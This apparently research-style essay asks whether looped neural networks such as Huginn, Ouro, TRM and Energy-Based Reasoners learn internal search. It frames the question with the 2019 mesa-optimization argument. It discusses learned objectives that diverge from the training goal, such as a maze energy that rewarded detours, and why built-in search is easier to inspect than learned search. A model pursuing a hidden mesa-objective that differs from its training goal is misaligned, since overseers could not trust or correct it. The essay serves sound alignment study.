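Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 100, the derivative of the expression is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. So the best x is 2 when there are 4 kinds of problem and 10 when there are 20.

| Search power x | Bits per problem, N = 4 | Bits per problem, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
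| 2 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 4.8 + 2 = 6.8 |
| 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

With four kinds of problem, search adds one bit to the 25 that tuning alone would provide. With 20 kinds it doubles the total, and training does best to spend its whole budget on the ability to search. (Beyond N = 20 the budget has run out, so x stays at 10.)

The model assumes that each kind of problem needs a different policy, so tuning for one kind doesn't help with another. It also assumes that the optimization power training needs to produce search, f(x), doesn't depend on N, that bits from tuning and bits from search add up, and that training finds the best split between them. Hubinger and colleagues call many of these simplifications questionable.

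The first assumption fails badly for Sudoku, because all puzzles share the same rules. A solver that only fills in forced digits can handle many puzzles without being tuned to particular ones. The last assumption is also doubtful, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it may never reach a good optimizer if the intermediate networks perform badly.

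Nobody knows f for a real network either. If any search required 100 bits to build before it provided any power, training with the budget above could never build one, however large N was. So the toy model describes a pressure that varied environments may put on training, but it can't show that this pressure produced a search in a given network, such as HRM.

### Short descriptions

They also argue from training's tendency to favour simple solutions. Suppose a network trains on a single long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a general procedure for finding a path through any maze has a fairly short description. If training selects for short descriptions, it might therefore produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though it has seen only one.

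That a procedure is short and general is only weak evidence that it is an optimizer. Dead-end filling has a short description and solves every maze that has a single route, without ever comparing routes. The prefix-sum rule is even shorter. A preference for short descriptions is a reason to expect looped networks to learn compact, general procedures, and the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues do behave as if they had learned one. It is a much weaker reason to expect the procedure to be a search.

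Hubinger and colleagues also list features of an architecture that should make mesa-optimizers more likely, and recurrent-depth networks have most of them:

- Capacity. An architecture that can express a wider range of computations is more likely to have an optimizer among them. Recurrent networks are one of their two examples.
- Stored state. A network that carries information from step to step can save intermediate results, which gives it more time to finish a long computation.
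- Weight sharing. Using the same weights in many places limits how much a network can memorize, and so favours compressed policies.

Penalizing run time, by contrast, discourages learned search, because a network that has to answer quickly does better with heuristics worked out in advance during training. In the extreme case, Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) that solves a given problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

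Users can run a looped network for as many steps as they like, but training still limits the number. Such limits can shape what a network learns. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, they set the speed of the frontier.

### What a loop costs

In the blog post *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger defends the argument from simplicity against the concern that it would stop applying as networks grew. Making networks larger often improves generalization even after they can fit their training data perfectly. Hubinger attributes this to a bias toward simpler solutions, which larger networks are better able to find. Because mesa-optimizers are "simple, compressed policies", training should then still favor them at any scale.

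A reply beneath the post raised the difficulty that an optimization algorithm repeats one cycle many times, while an ordinary feedforward network uses each weight only once per pass. An algorithm that takes five lines of code can therefore be very long when written out in the network's weights. To run ten rounds of a search, for example, the network needs ten sets of weights that do the same thing, and gradient descent has to find each set separately. Transformers do apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so the result of one application doesn't feed into the next.

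*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* develops the same objection into a general case against the 2019 predictions. Its author thought for a while that a published experiment had refuted the argument, because simplified one-layer transformers had learned a variant of gradient descent. The author later reinstated the argument, reasoning that the transformers learned this only with very particular training problems.

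Both the reply and the longer post make an exception for recurrent networks. A recurrent-depth network has to learn only one round of a search, and the architecture repeats it as often as the user wants. If the 2019 predictions come true anywhere, these networks are a good place to look. But the loop helps every other iterative procedure too. Dead-end filling and the advancing frontier benefit as much as gradient descent does, so recurrence removes an obstacle to learned search without favoring it over other procedures.

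### Search over answers

Designers who want a network to search don't have to wait for training to discover how. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, built a system called IREM around a network that gives a single number, the energy E(x, y), to a problem x and a proposed answer y. IREM begins with a random answer and improves it by gradient descent:

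y(t+1) = y(t) − λ∇E(x, y(t))

Here λ is the step size, and the gradient is with respect to the answer y. The run ends when the energy stops changing. During training, IREM takes a few steps, compares the resulting answer with the correct one, and adjusts the weights of E so that the same steps would end closer to the correct answer.

On one task, Du and colleagues trained IREM to compute the shortest distances between all pairs of points in networks of up to ten points. Its average squared error was 0.027 on networks of the same size and 0.046 on networks of 15 points. A feedforward model's error rose from 0.123 to 1.409, while an ordinary recurrent model's error stayed at about 0.11 to 0.13.

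Learning a score instead of a solver makes sense because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Du and colleagues use the example of a logical formula made of many short clauses. An energy that counts the unsatisfied clauses is quick to compute, but finding an assignment that satisfies all of them can take exponentially long, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A small network might therefore be able to represent the score but not the solver. The difficulty remains, because the descent still has to find the low point.

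*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to text and images. Its transformer receives a context and a candidate prediction, such as a set of probabilities for the next token, and outputs an energy. The prediction starts random, and gradient steps refine it until the energy settles. Gladstone and colleagues describe the network as a learned verifier whose gradient also generates the prediction. They report that it improved with scale up to 35 per cent faster than a strong standard transformer, and that extra computation at run time helped it 29 per cent more than the standard transformer on language tasks.

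In both systems, the candidates are answers, the objective is a number that the network computes, and each step follows the slope of that number. Both are optimizers by the same standard that makes gradient descent one.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

The Energy-Based Reasoners of Chen and colleagues apply the same method to the latent state of a looped puzzle solver. The update is

z(t+1) = z(t) − α∇E(z(t), x)

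To compute E, an Energy-Based Reasoner adds the encoded puzzle to the latent state z and passes the sum through two transformer blocks of the kind used in TRM. TRM uses the output of the blocks as the next state, whereas an Energy-Based Reasoner has a small extra layer that turns the output at each position into one number, and E is the sum of these numbers. The program then works backwards through the blocks to find how E would change with each component of z, and moves z in the direction that lowers E. The step is a gradient by construction, so the symmetry condition holds without having to be learned.

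The working version of this formula adds random noise to the state before each step, so that the run can escape poor local minima, and rescales the state afterwards to keep it from growing. An individual step can therefore raise the energy.

Training proceeds in segments of up to 21 steps. The loss compares the decoded grid with the solution over the last seven steps of a segment, and the next segment starts from the final state. Adjusting the weights requires differentiating through steps that are themselves derivatives, so training takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues also vary the number and size of the steps so that the energy doesn't depend on one schedule. In the full version, two runs work on each puzzle in parallel, and only the one closer to the solution affects the weights.

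A second term in the loss rewards the network when a run with a correct grid has nearly stopped changing and when a run with a wrong grid is still changing. This is meant to make correct answers, and only correct answers, into fixed points.

Neither term sets a target energy for any state. The loss depends on E only through its slopes, which determine where the run goes. Even so, runs that solve their puzzle end at lower energies than runs that fail, so Chen and colleagues start several runs from different random states and keep the one with the lowest final energy. On Sudoku-Extreme, this picks the right grid more often than keeping the run that has settled most completely, and almost as often as choosing with the answer key.

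The program also uses the slope to determine when to stop, and ending a run once the gradient is small enough cut the computation on Sudoku-Extreme by a factor of 10.8 with no loss of accuracy. With one run per puzzle, the 1.8-million-parameter network solved 99.4 per cent of the 422,786 test puzzles. With five runs per puzzle and the answer selected by energy, it solved 99.9 per cent. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) retrained the system three times to compare it with their own and obtained an average of 99.85 per cent.

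The energy is used to guide the updates, to stop them and to select among the results, whereas the known evaluations in HRM and TRM are used only for stopping and selection.

### Replacing the gradient step

Chen and colleagues tested how much the descent contributes by removing it. They kept the two transformer blocks and the rest of the training method but let the blocks produce the next state directly, as in an ordinary loop. Accuracy with a single run on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 98.96 to 60.05 per cent. (The first figure is below 99.4 because this comparison left out the parallel runs in training.)

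TRM and other loops with freely learned updates score far above 60 per cent on Sudoku, and the best of them come close to the Energy-Based Reasoner, so we can't conclude that ordinary loops are bad at Sudoku because they don't search. Chen and colleagues caution that their altered network isn't TRM, since it is smaller and keeps the original's noise, single latent state and convergence-based stopping. They developed these settings for energy descent, and an ordinary loop may need different ones.

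The same comparison shows how much the settings matter. When Chen and colleagues kept the gradient step but dropped the convergence term from the loss, accuracy fell to 45.32 per cent, lower than without the gradient step. Replacing that term with a learned halting head brought accuracy back to 92.42 per cent. Each of these ablations also comes from a single training run, and Hoover and colleagues found that HRM and TRM results vary by several points between runs.

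The two versions also differ in how much computation each step takes. The gradient step runs the network's blocks forwards and then backwards to find a slope, whereas a free update only runs them forwards. Two blocks may be too few to imitate in one forward pass what the gradient step computes in two passes. The experiment therefore shows that the gradient step helps a great deal in this design and with this training, but not whether the benefit comes from having an objective or from the extra computation per step.

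The result bears only indirectly on the main question for TRM and similar networks. If gradient descent on the weights could easily find an update that behaves like descent on a good energy, the free version should have found one and performed nearly as well. It didn't, which is mild evidence that training doesn't easily produce search even when the network has a loop. But the more successful free loops might have learned such an update, or they might have learned a good procedure of another kind. Comparing accuracies can't distinguish these cases.

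### When low energy means a wrong answer

An explicit objective can also be the wrong one. Training usually checks the answers that descent on the energy produces, so an energy can lead to the right answers on the training problems while ranking other states badly. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) acknowledges that one common method, which trains the energy's gradient to remove noise from corrupted answers, does not guarantee that the correct answer has the lowest energy. The paper adds a second loss that directly compares correct answers with incorrect ones.

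Chen and colleagues encountered a clear case with mazes, where the network had to output a shortest path. In their first design, each cell's contribution to the energy could be positive or negative, and training made the contributions of path cells negative. If each path cell contributed −0.1, a shortest path of 40 cells would contribute −4 and a detour of 60 cells −6, so descending the energy would favor the detour. Chen and colleagues changed the formula so that no cell's contribution could be negative. Training then gave path cells a higher energy than open ones, which discouraged detours.

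Throughout training, the loss favored the shortest path, but the learned energy favored something else, which nobody had intended. The same formula doesn't cause this problem on Sudoku, because every finished grid has 81 digits.

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) reports a more general failure. Its system encodes a problem, adjusts a sequence of latent states by gradient descent on a learned energy, and decodes the last state into an answer. On arithmetic expressions such as (3 + 7) × 2, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was 0.073, so energy accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in error.

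That number is weak evidence about energies in general, because this energy had learned hardly anything. Its surface was almost flat, the descent barely lowered the energy, and every method in the comparison, including one with no energy, scored near zero on arithmetic. The results on logic puzzles are more informative. There the energy fell steadily during the descent, so the optimization was working, but accuracy dropped from about 95 per cent when Johansson decoded the initial encoding directly to about 56 per cent after the descent.

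Johansson traces this mainly to how the parts were trained. The decoder was trained only on the initial encodings, and the descent moved the states outside the range it was trained on. The energy was trained to distinguish good sequences of states from perturbed ones, without any information about the decoded answers. IREM and the Energy-Based Reasoners avoid this separation because their training adjusts the energy so that the descent ends in correct answers. That probably explains why energy tracked error well when Du and colleagues plotted the two against each other for many candidate answers.

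### Learned objective, unlearned search

There is a good case that an Energy-Based Reasoner has a mesa-objective, because its energy function was learned in training, not specified by a programmer. The maze network shows that a learned energy function can differ from the base objective without its designers noticing until afterwards, which is the danger the concept was meant to capture. Someone mainly worried about that danger has little reason to care whether the descent procedure was learned or programmed.

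The case for calling an Energy-Based Reasoner a mesa-optimizer is weaker. In the 2019 account, training searches over possible algorithms and finds one that is an optimizer. But an Energy-Based Reasoner with random weights already performs gradient descent, though on a meaningless energy. Every setting of the weights gives an optimizer, so training only determines its objective.

Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement "hard-coded optimization", meaning that the designers supply the algorithm and only the objective is learned. They treat it as a possible alternative to mesa-optimization. Their two examples of networks that optimize also fit this pattern, since TreeQN uses a built-in tree search and Universal Planning Networks use built-in gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues mention learned versions of these algorithms only as possibilities. Universal Planning Networks are the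 closest precedent for Energy-Based Reasoners.

By the definition as written, Energy-Based Reasoners are optimizers with a learned objective but not mesa-optimizers. Their success therefore doesn't confirm the prediction that training produces search.

Building in a descent doesn't settle how much of the work the descent does, either. Suppose that somewhere inside the energy network there is a complete solver g, which computes the correct state from the puzzle alone, and that the energy is half the squared distance to its output:

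E(z, x) = ½‖z − g(x)‖²

The gradient is z − g(x), so a single step of size 1 lands on g(x). Formally this is gradient descent on an explicit objective, but g computes the solution before the descent begins. The function g could be a table of heuristics, a constructive procedure or a learned search. If it were a learned search, the hard-coded optimizer would contain a mesa-optimizer.

This is unlikely for Sudoku-Extreme. The energy network has only two transformer blocks, and even the 42-block feedforward network of Huang and colleagues failed on nearly all new puzzles. Energy-Based Reasoners also keep getting more accurate with many more segments than the four used in training. The possibility is harder to rule out for larger energy networks, including those that predict text.

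### Building search in on purpose

If search at run time helps a network generalize, as argued in 2019, engineers competing for performance should start building it in deliberately. The systems from IREM to Energy-Based Reasoners are some evidence that they have. This supports one premise of the 2019 predictions, that search is useful, but doesn't settle the other, that training will find search without engineers building it in.

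Building a search into the network may make learned search less likely. Training favors a learned optimizer only if one would improve performance, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that a strong built-in search leaves less to gain because the network already has most of the benefit. People can choose the built-in algorithm, limit how long it runs and read its objective at a known place in the program, all of which is much easier than looking for a learned search in the weights. This makes research on built-in optimizers attractive to people concerned about mesa-optimizers, even though such research also makes AI systems more capable.

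The argument has two conditions. The built-in search has to perform at least as well as what training would produce by itself, or competition will favour the alternative. It also has to be the kind of search the task rewards. A network with a built-in descent over Sudoku states could still develop another search for a problem that the descent doesn't help with, so building one in reduces the pressure to learn a search but doesn't prevent it. The built-in search can also have the wrong objective, as the maze detours show, but building it in gives a better chance of noticing the error.

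Hoover and colleagues provide an extreme example of such an objective in their CRAM system. Its energy is a sum of terms, one for each combination of values in a pair of cells plus one for each value in a single cell. Training uses only solved puzzles and never runs the search. It adjusts the terms so that, given the rest of the solution, the correct value of each cell is the most likely one. At run time, a separate program searches for a solution by filling the empty cells at random and changing them one at a time, mostly to lower the energy. CRAM solved 99.996 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme after 42 milliseconds of training on one processor.

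CRAM's objective can be read directly. In Sudoku, it learned costs that penalize equal digits in exactly the pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, without being given a list of those pairs. In mazes, it has 18 parameters, and Hoover and colleagues found that they describe dead-end filling.

That last result is surprising because dead-end filling looked like a procedure without an objective. A simplified energy shows how it can have one. Suppose each marked cell adds 1.5 to the energy, each pair of neighbouring marked cells subtracts 1, and every open cell starts marked. Unmarking a cell with one marked neighbour lowers the energy by 0.5, while unmarking a cell with two raises it by 0.5. If the start and the goal always stay marked, descending this energy removes dead ends one cell at a time and stops when only the route is left.

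But the route is only a local minimum of the energy. A route of 20 cells has an energy of 30 − 19 = 11, while marking only the start and the goal would give an energy of 3. The descent gives the right answer because it begins with all open cells marked, and a more thorough search for the lowest energy would erase the route.

A program that descends an energy and one that only counts neighbours can make the same sequence of moves. Under the 2019 definition, only the first has an explicit objective, so an observer couldn't tell from the moves alone whether a program has one. The difference is easy to see in CRAM because its energy is written out as a short list of numbers, but if a TRM had learned to fill dead ends, someone would have to examine its weights to find out which method it used.

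CRAM's readability depends on the simplicity of its tasks. Hoover and colleagues also wrote energies by hand for all of their benchmarks, using at most three distinct weights in each, and these energies solved every test puzzle. They therefore warn that high accuracy on such puzzles is weak evidence of harder reasoning, and they expect CRAM's simple energy to struggle with tasks like those in ARC-AGI. Larger energy networks can represent more complicated objectives, but their weights are about as hard to read as those of any other transformer.

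## What the loops do in language models

Unlike a Sudoku solver, a language model has no single correct state for its loop to settle on, because many words can reasonably follow the same sentence. Researchers also can't evaluate its states by counting broken rules, as they can in Sudoku. The training of Huginn and Ouro doesn't reward convergence, but Huginn's state usually settles, and both models do much better with several loops than with one.

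### Which layers loop

Huginn has eight layers: two in the prelude, four in the core that loops, and two in the coda. A run of 32 loops therefore applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each training sequence, averaging 32 with occasional much longer runs, and computed gradients through only the last eight loops. The state starts as random noise, and every loop receives the prelude's encoding of the text again.

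Ouro loops all its layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops, but the loss became unstable, so they used four for the rest of training. Ouro receives the text only at the start, and training scores its prediction after every loop.

Most of Huginn's improvement late in training depends on looping. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 53.6 to 69.9 per cent with 32 loops, but only from 34.0 to 34.9 per cent with one. The gains shrink as loops are added. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the finished model scores 28.0 per cent with 4 loops, 35.2 with 8, 37.7 with 16 and 38.2 with 32.

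*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trains four-layer language models that loop up to 12 times and finds that accuracy grows roughly as α log D + β, where D is the total number of layers applied. Models without a loop follow a curve of the same form as they get deeper, so the curve is not evidence of a special process such as search.

Ouro gets worse when it runs for more loops than in training:

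| Loops | Smaller Ouro, MMLU (general knowledge) | Larger Ouro tuned for reasoning, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.0% |

The fall from 70 to 39 per cent on AIME 2024 is large, even though the test has only 30 problems. If the loop lowered an internal measure of error that tracked answer quality well, it should keep a good answer once it had one. The decline is therefore evidence against such a measure in Ouro, at least beyond the four loops used in training.

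Ouro's exit gate learns to evaluate progress and decide when to stop looping, like the halting heads of HRM and TRM. In a separate phase of training, Zhu and colleagues taught the gate to favour continuing when the latest loop had lowered the prediction loss by more than 0.005. They froze the rest of the model during this phase, so this training can't have made the loop's updates depend on the gate's evaluation. On MMLU, a rule that stopped looping when the state had changed very little scored within one or two percentage points of the gate.

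### A cycle of fixed points

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (April 2026) tracked the state layer by layer inside the loop. They studied Huginn, the smaller Ouro, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted from an ordinary language model into a looped one. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's output at every loop was from its output at the 128th, which they used as an approximate fixed point. This distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

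Each layer has its own fixed point. Suppose the loop consists of layers B₁ to B₄, and a state z returns to z after all four. Then the state after the first layer, B₁(z), also returns to itself one loop later, as do the states after the second and third. The state therefore follows the same closed path, with four stops, in every loop.

Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern must stop changing when its input does, and their measurements are consistent with this. We can learn little from this about which algorithm the loop runs, because any algorithm looks repetitive once its state has converged.

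Convergence may depend more on design than on training. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer loops with random weights. Most types converged when they received the input again at every loop, and none converged without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps prevented convergence even with the repeated input. Huginn also receives its input at every loop, so an untrained network of its type might well converge too. The constrained networks of Bear and colleagues would also converge without training.

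The states of a few tokens don't settle to a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues found that the state for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette went into an orbit, and the state for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues confirm that this happens but is rare. The orbits are hard to reconcile with Geiping and colleagues' suggestion that all such loops can be understood as learning the equivalent of an energy gradient. A state that circles forever can't be descending any fixed energy, and one that spirals inwards, like the two-dimensional example, isn't doing plain gradient descent.

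### Each pass resembles an ordinary model

Layers in an ordinary transformer tend to work in stages. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages within each loop. To measure mixing, they scored how evenly each token spreads its attention over the tokens it can see, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal on all of them). They also trained probes on every layer and decoded every layer's state as if it were the last layer's.

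The converted Llama repeats the middle stages of the original model in every loop. Ouro, which was trained as a looped model from the start, also goes through mixing stages like Llama's in each loop. Parcae resembles a version of itself trained with a single pass. Huginn's mixing stages match no known ordinary model. In Ouro's later loops, the early layers convert the state out of the form that suits next-token prediction, and the late layers convert it back.

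So each of Ouro's loops seems to process the text again from a better starting point, which is a natural way to refine an answer without comparing candidates. However, the mixing score measures only how widely attention spreads, and two quite different computations could have the same score.

### When extra loops stay usable

Blayney and colleagues tested whether stability matters for running more loops than in training. They trained small variants of Parcae in which a number, ρ, controls how much of the old state each loop carries over directly. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the state stayed stable and the model predicted text about as well with more than 16 loops as with 16 or fewer. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, predictions got worse beyond 16 loops, and the stages drifted from their trained pattern.

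A looped model can also fail without its state growing much. Ouro normalizes its state at the end of every loop, and Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, removed this step from the trained model. On true-or-false questions about logic circuits, the larger Ouro's accuracy fell from 64 per cent at four loops to zero, although the state never became much more than twice as large as after one loop. The model no longer answered "true" or "false" at all. But when the researchers trained small models without the normalization from the beginning, they did at least as well as models trained with it, and better when run for more loops than in training.

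Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the loop at run time has to match the loop used in training. In the small models, retraining only the output layer recovered a third of the accuracy lost by changing the loop, and also retraining the last layer of the block recovered all of it. Whether extra loops help thus depends partly on whether the later layers can still use the state the loop produces. Extra loops could fail to help even when the block is an excellent internal optimizer, while improving the results of a simple local rule.

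### One program or a deeper network?

A looped model can be described as one program run repeatedly or as a deeper network that happens to reuse its weights. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (September 2026), Wang and Reid tested both descriptions on the larger Ouro and on Huginn with 16 loops.

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, is an average of derivatives over 1,000 passages of text:

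J = average of ∂h_later/∂h_earlier

where h_earlier and h_later are the states at two layers. J describes how a small change at the earlier layer typically affects the later one. Applying J to a state and decoding the result gives a list of words that the state makes more likely.

Wang and Reid first compared maps of how each layer of Ouro affects the final output. Maps for the same layer in different loops had an average cosine similarity of 0.68, no higher than the 0.71 for all pairs of layers (identical maps would score 1). A layer's effect depended on how much computation was still to come, as in a deeper network. One might instead expect a layer to have similar effects in different loops if the model were one program run repeatedly.

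Wang and Reid then compared maps of how each layer affects the end of its own loop, and these maps did repeat across loops. In Ouro, maps from matching positions in different loops had a similarity of 0.885, against 0.716 for mismatched positions. In Huginn, maps leading to the ends of the eighth and twelfth loops had a similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when they shifted one map by a loop.

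Both descriptions are thus correct, but neither is evidence for or against search. Gradient descent and the prefix-sum rule both repeat the same operation at every step, and in both, the effect of an early change on the final result depends on how many steps remain. The figure for Huginn is also less striking than it looks, because Huginn's states have probably almost settled by the eighth loop, and derivatives taken at nearly identical states will be nearly identical.

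The early loops are more informative. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, Ouro's state after the first loop produces words such as "footwear". "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, appears in the second loop and remains in the later ones. When the riddle asks for the currency before 2002, traces of "euro" peak in the second loop and then fade while "Italy" grows stronger, and Ouro correctly answers "lira". The fading of "euro" looks a little like the elimination of a plausible but wrong answer, but "Italy" is a step towards the answer rather than a rival to "euro", and the fading could be a side effect of working out the right country.

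Wang and Reid also altered the states by replacing an intermediate concept, such as one country with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro this worked in 38 per cent of 192 trials when they kept the change in place through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21 per cent when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer typically rose to seventh place among all tokens and then dropped to 44th as later loops restored the old answer. The later loops could not repair all damage to the state. Deleting one concept from loop 2 changed none of 42 correct answers, but deleting the ten components that best described the state left only 6 correct.

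Replacing the text that re-enters Huginn at each loop with a prompt that differed in one word changed the answer to suit the new prompt in all 30 trials, even when the replacement came only at loop 12 of 16. The answers of Bansal and colleagues' maze networks likewise largely followed the input when the networks received the state from another maze. So in text, as in the puzzle solvers, where the loop ends up depends more on the input than on the state's history. The prefix-sum rule shows that this kind of recovery doesn't require the model to detect a bad answer.

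The lens could easily miss a learned score, because it describes states in single words and a running estimate of answer quality may not correspond to any word.

### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

The clearest case of a looped transformer that optimizes comes from a problem much simpler than text. The prompt lists n examples, each an input x_i with an output y_i = w*·x_i for some hidden vector w*. The network must predict the output for one more input. It can do so by starting from w = 0 and improving w by gradient descent on the squared errors:

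w(t+1) = w(t) + (A/n) Σ_i (y_i − w(t)·x_i) x_i

Here A is a preconditioner.

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention layer that loops L times. The layer can carry out gradient descent without storing the weights w explicitly. The position for each example holds its remaining error, y_i − w(t)·x_i, and each loop updates these errors exactly as one step of gradient descent would.

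For the two one-dimensional examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the hidden w* is 2. The errors start at 2 and 4. With A set to 0.5, w is 2.5 after one loop and the errors are −0.5 and −1. After two loops, w is 1.875 and the errors are 0.125 and 0.25. For a new input of 3, the predictions after one, two and three loops are 7.5, 5.625 and about 6.09, and they approach the correct value of 6.

This network is an optimizer by the same standard that makes gradient descent one. Its state explicitly contains the errors, which determine the next step. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest training loss performs L such steps, with A close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance. They also prove that training gets close to this solution when the covariance is the identity matrix.

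It is less clear that training found the optimizer. Gatmiry and colleagues fixed most of the weights in advance, leaving only A and a vector u to learn. Their first proof shows that the best u is zero, which gives exact gradient descent. Their proof about training sets u to zero from the start, so every choice of A produces a step computed from the gradient. Training therefore selects only the preconditioner, because the designers have already chosen the method, as with Energy-Based Reasoners.

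The setting is also narrow in that the attention is linear, the inputs are Gaussian and the outputs contain no noise. The first proof requires extremely long prompts, with more than 650 million examples for ten-dimensional inputs and two loops, although in experiments the learned A came close to the predicted one with fewer examples than input dimensions. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) avoids the need for so many examples in a closely related task, provided that they vary by similar amounts in every direction. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the error bound of Gatmiry and colleagues was no better than a single gradient step can achieve, and proves a stronger bound that shows a benefit with two or more loops.

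Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with two or five loops. These networks kept reducing their error when run for more loops, even on inputs with a different covariance, as we would expect if they were really performing descent. Ouro does not keep improving in this way on text.

### Signals of correct answers in Huginn

Gatmiry's network can compute its errors because the prompt supplies the correct outputs for its examples. A model answering a question has no such outputs, so any score would have to be an estimate. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, looked for such an estimate in Huginn. They ran Huginn five times on each training problem from different random starting states, then trained a separate classifier to predict from the sequence of latent states whether the answer would be correct.

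The classifier was evaluated by the probability that it scores a random correct run above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the classifier reached nearly 1.0 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and about 0.8 on short Python programming tasks. Including more loops improved the score up to a point. Runs that led to correct answers also tended to follow similar paths, while incorrect runs were more scattered.

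Du, Dong and Ning then used the classifier to choose among runs. A run with score r passes with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the best score among the runs for that problem and β sets how strict the selection is. With β = 0.2, for instance, a run that scores 0.5 when the best scores 0.9 passes about 14 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, this selection raised accuracy from 32.6 to 38.5 per cent, while a majority vote reached 33.3. On SVAMP, accuracy rose only from 51.7 to 53.8 per cent.

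That second gain is surprisingly small for a nearly perfect classifier. A likely explanation is that Huginn usually gives the same answer whatever its starting state, which leaves few different answers to choose from. If so, the classifier may have succeeded mostly by identifying which problems Huginn can solve, and less by telling good attempts at the same problem from bad ones. Only the latter ability would help a search among answers.

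The paper's experiments support the claim that a trained classifier can predict success from the model's states. This is weaker than the subtitle, which says that the model "secretly encodes reward signals in its latent thoughts". Du, Dong and Ning didn't test whether the information in the states affects Huginn's updates, as it would have to if it were a learned score. In HRM, probes also predicted correctness well, but removing the information they relied on had no special effect. The signal isn't specific to loops either, since the same method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an ordinary language model, from 30.6 to 53.4 per cent on GSM8K.

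### Candidates and scores in text

Zhu and colleagues describe looping as a search through a graph of facts that the model knows. They prove that a simplified one-layer loop can determine which facts connect to which in a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the longest connection's length. Each loop joins short paths into ones about twice as long, as a parallel scan does. This finds all the connections at once without ranking them, so it isn't a search in the 2019 sense. The proof also relies on simplifications that don't hold for Ouro.

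A better argument for search starts from Ouro's predictions. After each loop, the model can use its current state to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next loop starts from that state. One could call the tokens candidates and the probabilities their scores. Ouro's answers also change between loops. When Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. Random yes-or-no answers would agree on about 500, so much of the change was probably a general shift from one answer to the other rather than a reconsideration of each pair.

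Every language model scores its whole vocabulary, and that alone doesn't make it an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The loop would add search only if the scores from one pass affected which possibilities the next pass explored. The experiments on Huginn and Ouro neither show this nor rule it out. The regression networks show that a looped transformer can base each step on its own errors when the prompt lets it compute them. A good place to look for this in a large language model would be a text prompt with several worked examples, which would also give the model known answers to compare its guesses with.

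## What other definitions of optimization say

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition depends on internal structure, which is the hardest thing to observe in a trained network, so we can't yet tell whether Huginn meets it. Other definitions depend on how a system behaves when someone disturbs it, whether it can try several options, whether it computes each answer afresh, or how many kinds of problem it accepts. Some of these can already be applied to Huginn, but they don't all give the same answer.

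### Basins, targets and recovery

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system purely by what it does. Such a system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a state in a much smaller set, the target configuration set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't require the system to consider candidates or compute a score.

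The essay's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Each step is

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

If someone pauses the program and overwrites x with a different number, the next steps correct it and the program still ends at 1.414. Most software would crash or produce a wrong result if someone did this.

Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but some guesses fail. The program reaches 1.414 from any x between 0 and about 15.8. From −1 it goes to −1.414 instead. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so it stops immediately. From 30 the first step lands near −78, and after that the numbers grow without limit. The essay does say that every basin of attraction has a boundary. Looped puzzle solvers can fail in similar ways, by settling on a wrong answer or never settling.

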